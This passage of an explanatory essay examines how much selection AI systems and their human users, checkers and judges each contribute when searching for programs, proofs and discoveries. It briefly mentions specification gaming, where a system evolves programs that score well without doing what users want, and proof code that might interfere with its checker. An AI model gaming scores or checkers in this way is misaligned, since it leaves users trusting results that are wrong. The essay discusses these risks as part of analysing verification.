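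If we use only the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that our existence didn't guarantee. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other lineages. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal does not take extreme luck. But these cases are not evidence about any luck that all these animals share, such as the origin of nerve cells, and no other species has made the last step to human-level intelligence.

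The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, so humans appeared roughly 80 percent of the way through the available time. Suppose that our evolution required n hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that the last one happens in the first 80 percent of the period is about 0.8^n. This is 21 percent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred, so there were probably only a few hard steps. But the calculation limits only the number of steps, not their difficulty, and a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit the timing.

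The physicist Brandon Carter had already argued from the timing of our evolution that intelligence is rare. He assumed that Earth would be habitable for about 10 billion years in all. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer than a planet stays habitable, it would evolve on only a few planets, at about the time it did on ours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is mixed under the self-sampling assumption, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

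### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it on a computer would take a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much would be needed to simulate every nervous system involved. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10^24, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to include all other animals. They then ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of activity in 10^25 neurons within one year.

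The amount of computation required depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of a neuron's activity, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as many as the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take a thousandth as many as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, though their own inputs seem to put the lower end at 10^34. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. Computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate a century of progress would only just reach 10^31.

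Over a year, the range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a central estimate of about 10^41, near the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, by treating the average ancestor's brain as similar to a small worm's. Both estimates are tiny compared with the 4 × 10^304 steps that Levin search might need to find a program of only 1,000 bits, which shows that evolution was far from trying possibilities blindly.

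Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, such as evolving immune systems and repeating mutations that are always fatal, and they could select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. But the computer would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, and if intelligence is rare, it would have to simulate many planets to get one success. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument can succeed if it relies on simulated evolution.

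The version that leaves the method open has held up better. The AI models that proved the recent results about 3-SAT were trained by small, guided corrections, not by simulating a billion years of animal life and waiting for lucky mutations. But they also learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how hard the search would be without intelligent examples to learn from.

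## Who selects when AI systems search for programs and proofs

Many AI systems now work rather like the monkeys. A language model writes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, and a selection procedure keeps one of them. Researchers can measure generation and selection separately by counting how often a right answer appears among the attempts and how often the procedure chooses it.

### Ten thousand attempts at a maths problem

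Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Large Language Monkeys* after the infinite monkey theorem. They had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times, starting afresh each time, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. They point out that any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. They wanted to know how much coverage models would reach in a practical number of attempts.

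In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, attempted 128 problems from a collection called MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44 percent with 10,000, which left only two problems unsolved.

Brown and colleagues also tried automatic ways of choosing one answer from up to 10,000 candidates. A majority vote selects the most common answer. Another method uses a second AI model, called a reward model, to score the answers and selects the one with the highest score. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems answered correctly. The candidates included the right answer for 126 of the 128 problems, but that method chose it for only about 53. On the hardest problems, the right answer may appear only a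 few times in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare to win a majority vote.

The results were very different when a program could check the candidates. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports from software projects, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43 percent with one. The tests selected the repairs, so every gain in coverage was also a gain in bugs fixed. Making more attempts with a weaker model could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug with the stronger GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39.

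Coverage can overstate what a model can do, because answers to maths problems are checked without checking the reasoning. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 10,000 random guesses are almost certain to include it. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 percent of the MATH problems with one attempt at each and 57 percent with 10,000, and guessing probably accounts for some of the increase.

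Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, also examined the model's reasoning. Their model attempted each of 441 hard geometry problems 16 times. A single attempt was right 24.2 percent of the time, at least one of the 16 was right for 68.9 percent of the problems, and the best-known kind of weighted vote chose the right answer for 38.0 percent. They then picked one correctly answered solution for each of 195 problems and asked GPT-5.4 whether the reasoning followed from the given facts. It approved only 12, whereas a checker that tests only the final number would have accepted all 195. People who rechecked 20 of GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with all of them. The audit covered a chosen set of solutions, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

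### What a selector needs to know

More attempts do not help a procedure that cannot tell good candidates from bad ones. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues prove this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) using an example with ten doors, one of which sets off an alarm. A generator suggests doors at random, with equal probability. Each suggestion has a nine in ten chance of being good, so a good one will almost certainly appear within a few tries. But the suggestions look the same whichever door has the alarm, so a procedure that sees only the suggestions cannot reliably prefer a good door to the bad one.

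The consequences are worse if nine doors have alarms and only one is safe. Coverage still approaches 100 percent as the number of suggestions grows, but the chance of choosing the safe door stays at one in ten. A majority vote does not help, because the generator is equally likely to suggest each door. Voting works only when the generator produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and then the generator has already done part of the selecting.

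The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as tests, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows something about the task. It can be quite weak. Suppose that a judge who compares a right candidate with a wrong one prefers the right one 60 percent of the time. If the judge's votes are independent, the majority of 231 votes will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In general, a judge who is right with probability 1/2 + σ gives a wrong majority after r votes with probability at most

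exp(−2rσ²).

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested such a procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, made eight attempts at each task. AI critics then rejected attempts that seemed faulty, and AI judges compared the remaining ones in pairs. The critics and judges could not see the hidden tests used to grade the attempts.

| | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
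| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, chosen by the AI critics and judges | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, chosen by someone who always recognises a right one | 79.0% |

The procedure achieved 78 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have given, far better than the 2024 result, where the gap between coverage and selection was more than fifty points. Of the 118 tasks it failed, about 105 had no right candidate among the eight, so better judging could not have solved them. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage only to 79.2 percent. A monkey typing at random always has some chance of producing the right repair, but if a model has none, more attempts will not help.

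In another experiment, they measured the value of information by fixing a set of candidates from a different model and changing only what the judges could see. When the judges could consult the rest of the software project, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent, so the extra selection came from the project's files.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how much generating more answers can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for this limit, extending the calculation of the chance of passing by luck to a procedure that must submit one answer.

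Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, right or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The procedure generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. At least one candidate is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted candidate is right with probability a/s. The chance of submitting a right answer is therefore

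(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this approaches a/s and never exceeds it. In the table's example, one candidate in ten is right and the checker accepts 90 percent of the right ones.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success if the checker accepts 10% of wrong candidates | Success if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 91% |

A hundred candidates almost certainly include a correct one, but the one chosen using the more lenient checker is correct only half the time, and adding another million candidates would not change that rate.

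AI judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a selection of maths problems, and found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges agreed less often on wrong answers, and using nine judgements instead of one raised the share of questions solved by up to 4.8 percentage points.

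Attempts by the same model also tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27 percent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96 percent of the problems. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A checker can accept a larger share of wrong programs when they come from a better generator. In data from 17 models on a set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. The likely reason is that more capable models make subtler mistakes. Most of a monkey's wrong programs crash or print nonsense, so even a crude test rejects them, but a capable model's wrong program may fail only in a case that nobody thought to test. People who replace the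 monkey with a better generator therefore need to improve the checker as well.

### Why a language model is not a monkey

In all these experiments, choosing among the generated candidates is a small part of the total selection. Choosing one attempt out of 10,000 supplies at most 13.3 bits. If a language model writes a particular 1,000-bit program once in 10,000 attempts, that choice supplies about 13 of the 1,000 bits needed to single out the program, and the model's training and the problem description supply the other 987.

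Language models are trained mostly to predict text that people wrote. Programmers have usually run and corrected a program before publishing it, and thrown away the versions that failed, so published code has already been selected. Mathematicians likewise publish the proofs that worked. A model that learns to predict this text learns to favour the kinds of programs and proofs that people kept. Kontoyiannis's educated monkey has a little of this advantage for English, but a language model has also learned what typical working code looks like.

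Developers then select further by choosing the training data. Yue and Qu trained their geometry model on 4,901 worked solutions, all of which had reached the right answer. Leaving out wrong solutions made the model less likely to produce similar ones, so the later selection procedure had fewer to reject.

Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion adjustable numbers, on problems from programming contests. None of the models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B, with about two billion adjustable numbers, solved 0.02 percent of the problems in one attempt and 7.1 percent in 10,000. Model size does not account for the difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen less code in training, but they did not test this explanation.

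*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that might seem to show the opposite, that a language model is no better than chance. The model had two tasks. One was to find a rule for deciding the order of jobs in a factory, using records of real orders. The other was to find a rule for how much computing work cars should hand over to roadside equipment, using the routes of Beijing taxis. In each of 100 trials per task, the model proposed 20 rules, with feedback after each, and a random generator produced another 20. A checker removed the rules that broke the task's constraints, and the procedure kept the best remaining rule from each set.

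On the cases used for selection, the best random rule beat the model's best rule in 48 percent of the factory trials and 46 percent of the taxi trials. Pooling the random rules with the model's gave better factory rules on new cases, but not better taxi rules. A stricter checker did not reliably help. For the taxis, a strict stress test reduced the model's average advantage over random rules from 0.10 to 0.06 on the researchers' scale. In one trial, the test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on a new case, and the rule chosen instead scored zero.

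It is hard to conclude much from the model's poor showing, partly because the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is tiny and ran on a laptop. More importantly, the researchers had already done most of the selecting when they decided what a rule could look like. Each factory rule was a set of weights for seven features they had chosen in advance, so unlike a monkey at a keyboard, the random generator almost always produced a rule that ran and made some sense. Chen and colleagues also made this comparison after seeing their results, and they plan a further experiment to test it properly.

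A language model may still produce something that people have not already selected. A person who learns to program by reading other people's code also benefits from their selection, and can still write a program that nobody has written before. The important distinction is whether training supplied the answer or a general ability to find answers. This is hard to tell for the software tasks, because the projects are public and a model may have read the actual repair, so a proof that nobody had found before is a better test.

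### Programs that get a second draft

Unlike the procedures described so far, systems that evolve programs use information from failed attempts. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, people supply a problem, a starting program and a scoring function. Language models propose changes to the program, the scoring function tests each new version, and the system builds further versions from the successful ones. This works like Dawkins's weasel program, except that the mutations come from a much better source and the scoring function need not contain the answer.

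Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, describe a smaller system that shows how the parts fit together. It runs for only one round of improvement, so it is closer to a second draft than to a long evolution. For a programming problem it works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate programs.
2. The same model judges each program against a list of criteria and ranks them.
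3. If all the scores are low, or too many of the judgements are uncertain, the model writes three more programs. One repairs the winner, one repairs the runner-up, and one tries a new approach.
4. The system discards any new program that does not compile, fails the public tests or duplicates an earlier one.
5. The model judges the remaining new programs alongside the original winner, using the same criteria, and submits the best.

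A second draft can be correct even when all of the first five candidates are wrong and choosing among them would fail, and on some problems it was. The overall gains were modest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Gemma 4 31B solved 83.2 percent with its first candidate, 87.6 percent by choosing among five, and 88.9 percent with the second draft. Across two models and eight sets of problems, the second draft beat plain selection in nine of the sixteen comparisons, tied in four and did worse in three.

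The table compares what people and machines contribute to each system.

| Contribution | AlphaEvolve | Tomihari and Ichikawa's system |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People |
| First program | People | Language model |
| Standard for judging programs | People write a scoring function | People write the required criteria, and the model adds others for each problem |
| Applying the standard | The scoring function runs automatically | The model judges, and public tests remove some failures |
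| New versions | Language models | Language model |
| Choosing which versions to build on | The system | The system |
| Final choice | People decide whether to use the result | The system submits one program |

People also wrote the text used to train the models in both systems. AlphaEvolve's users have more to do before the search starts, because they must turn what they want into a score that a computer can calculate. If they get the score wrong, the system will evolve a program that scores well but doesn't do what they want. Tomihari and Ichikawa's users can describe the problem in words, but they depend on a model to evaluate its own output.

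A language model's opinion of a program complicates the distinction between a picker and a selection procedure. No person makes a judgement while the model runs, so it counts as a fixed procedure. But nobody could write down the model's standards for good code. It learned them from text in which people wrote, corrected and criticised programs, so a sceptic who credits the intelligence to human pickers has a better case against an AI judge than against a multiplication checker, even though no person judged the candidates themselves.

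### A proof that a computer could check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note, with the proof itself written as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

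The people who maintain Lean certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they guarded against three ways in which the check could mislead:

- The code might prove a different theorem. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
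- The checker might have a bug. Several checkers by different authors accepted the proof, and two of these come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false one.
- The code might interfere with the checker. The checkers therefore read a lifeless copy of the proof and never ran the original code.

Few selection procedures are checked this thoroughly. Rubinstein ran further checks on university computers, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors.

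The computers did all this without anyone understanding the proof. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. So the objection's second premise, that recognising the right candidate takes intelligence, is false for the most famous proof of 2026. Lean's checkers are built for mathematics in general and contain no knowledge of this particular proof, just as Levin devised his search for all well-defined problems. Like the proofs in Hutter's search, a Lean proof covers every case.

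But checking the finished proof was only the last selection. Before that, somebody or something had to choose an approach when many lead nowhere, and a proof checker is little help with that. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it is a step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. Sunkaraneni and colleagues make the general point that a checker of completed answers does not necessarily give any information about which unfinished answer to pursue.

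In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge was well qualified to guide it, having been a junior fellow at Harvard's Society of Fellows. So an expert did some of the selecting early in the search, and Claude did more of it later.

Counting bits does not settle how to divide the credit. If Alpöge gave a hundred pieces of advice, each picking one direction out of a thousand, he would have supplied about 1,000 bits. A later version of the proof has 76,000 lines, and if each line took even ten bits to select, the whole proof would take 760,000 bits. On these invented figures, Alpöge supplied little more than a tenth of one percent of the selection. Yet a single hint that rules out 999 directions in a thousand could make the search a thousand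 times shorter. There might have been no proof without such a hint, and if so, Alpöge's role would resemble Ashby's with the telephone directory.

Mathematicians have divided the credit for the proof differently. The Lean community blog congratulates Alpöge on "this achievement", while Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge/Claude proof. Anyone can rerun the checkers to confirm that the proof is correct, but this won't reveal who had the ideas.

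### An enzyme with no automatic checker

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a discovery in biology that was much harder to assess. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of DNA data that found an enzyme system that somewhat resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic wrote that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

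Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the AI worked mostly on its own. According to Anthropic's figures, relayed by the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web in *Anthropic descubre enzimas con Claude* (2026), in 21 hours the agents identified more than 200,000 candidate genes and narrowed them to 20 for closer study. Keeping one candidate in 10,000 is a selection of about 13 bits, and choosing one of the 20 would take another four.

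The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputes that the agents did this by themselves. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), he had been working on the enzyme system for four years at the University of Copenhagen, where his team often used Claude and gave it important findings. In the October CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. He did not accuse the company of copying it deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

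Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026, reprinted from a September New York Times story). If so, the Copenhagen findings could not have reached the agents by either route.

The coincidence is weak evidence for either side. If the pattern is present in the DNA, two competent searches may find it independently. The selection would then have come from the data and from the searchers' general knowledge of what an unusual enzyme looks like. But the coincidence would also be likely if someone had told the agents roughly where to look.

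Humans could have contributed a lot even if they gave "only high-level direction", as Anthropic says. An instruction to look for enzymes near repeated stretches of DNA might sound high-level but could exclude nearly all of the database. In the same announcement, the company describes a way of working in which AI agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", and says that one team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. Scientists who train a model in a subject can pass on much of their sense of what is worth pursuing without giving it any instructions during the search.

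The question of who selects is more important here than in the Riemann case because there is no checker. A computer can verify that a stretch of DNA contains certain repeats, but not that a new enzyme system is interesting. In early October nobody yet knew what this one did, so the agents or the scientists had to use judgement to decide that it deserved attention.

Records of the search could show who selected the system. The agents' instructions would show how specifically they were directed, and their logs would show whether an agent or a person first singled out this system among the 20. An outsider would also need to know how many similar searches Anthropic had run. If the scientists looked through the results of many searches and announced the most promising, they did some of the selecting, even if they never interfered while the agents were working.
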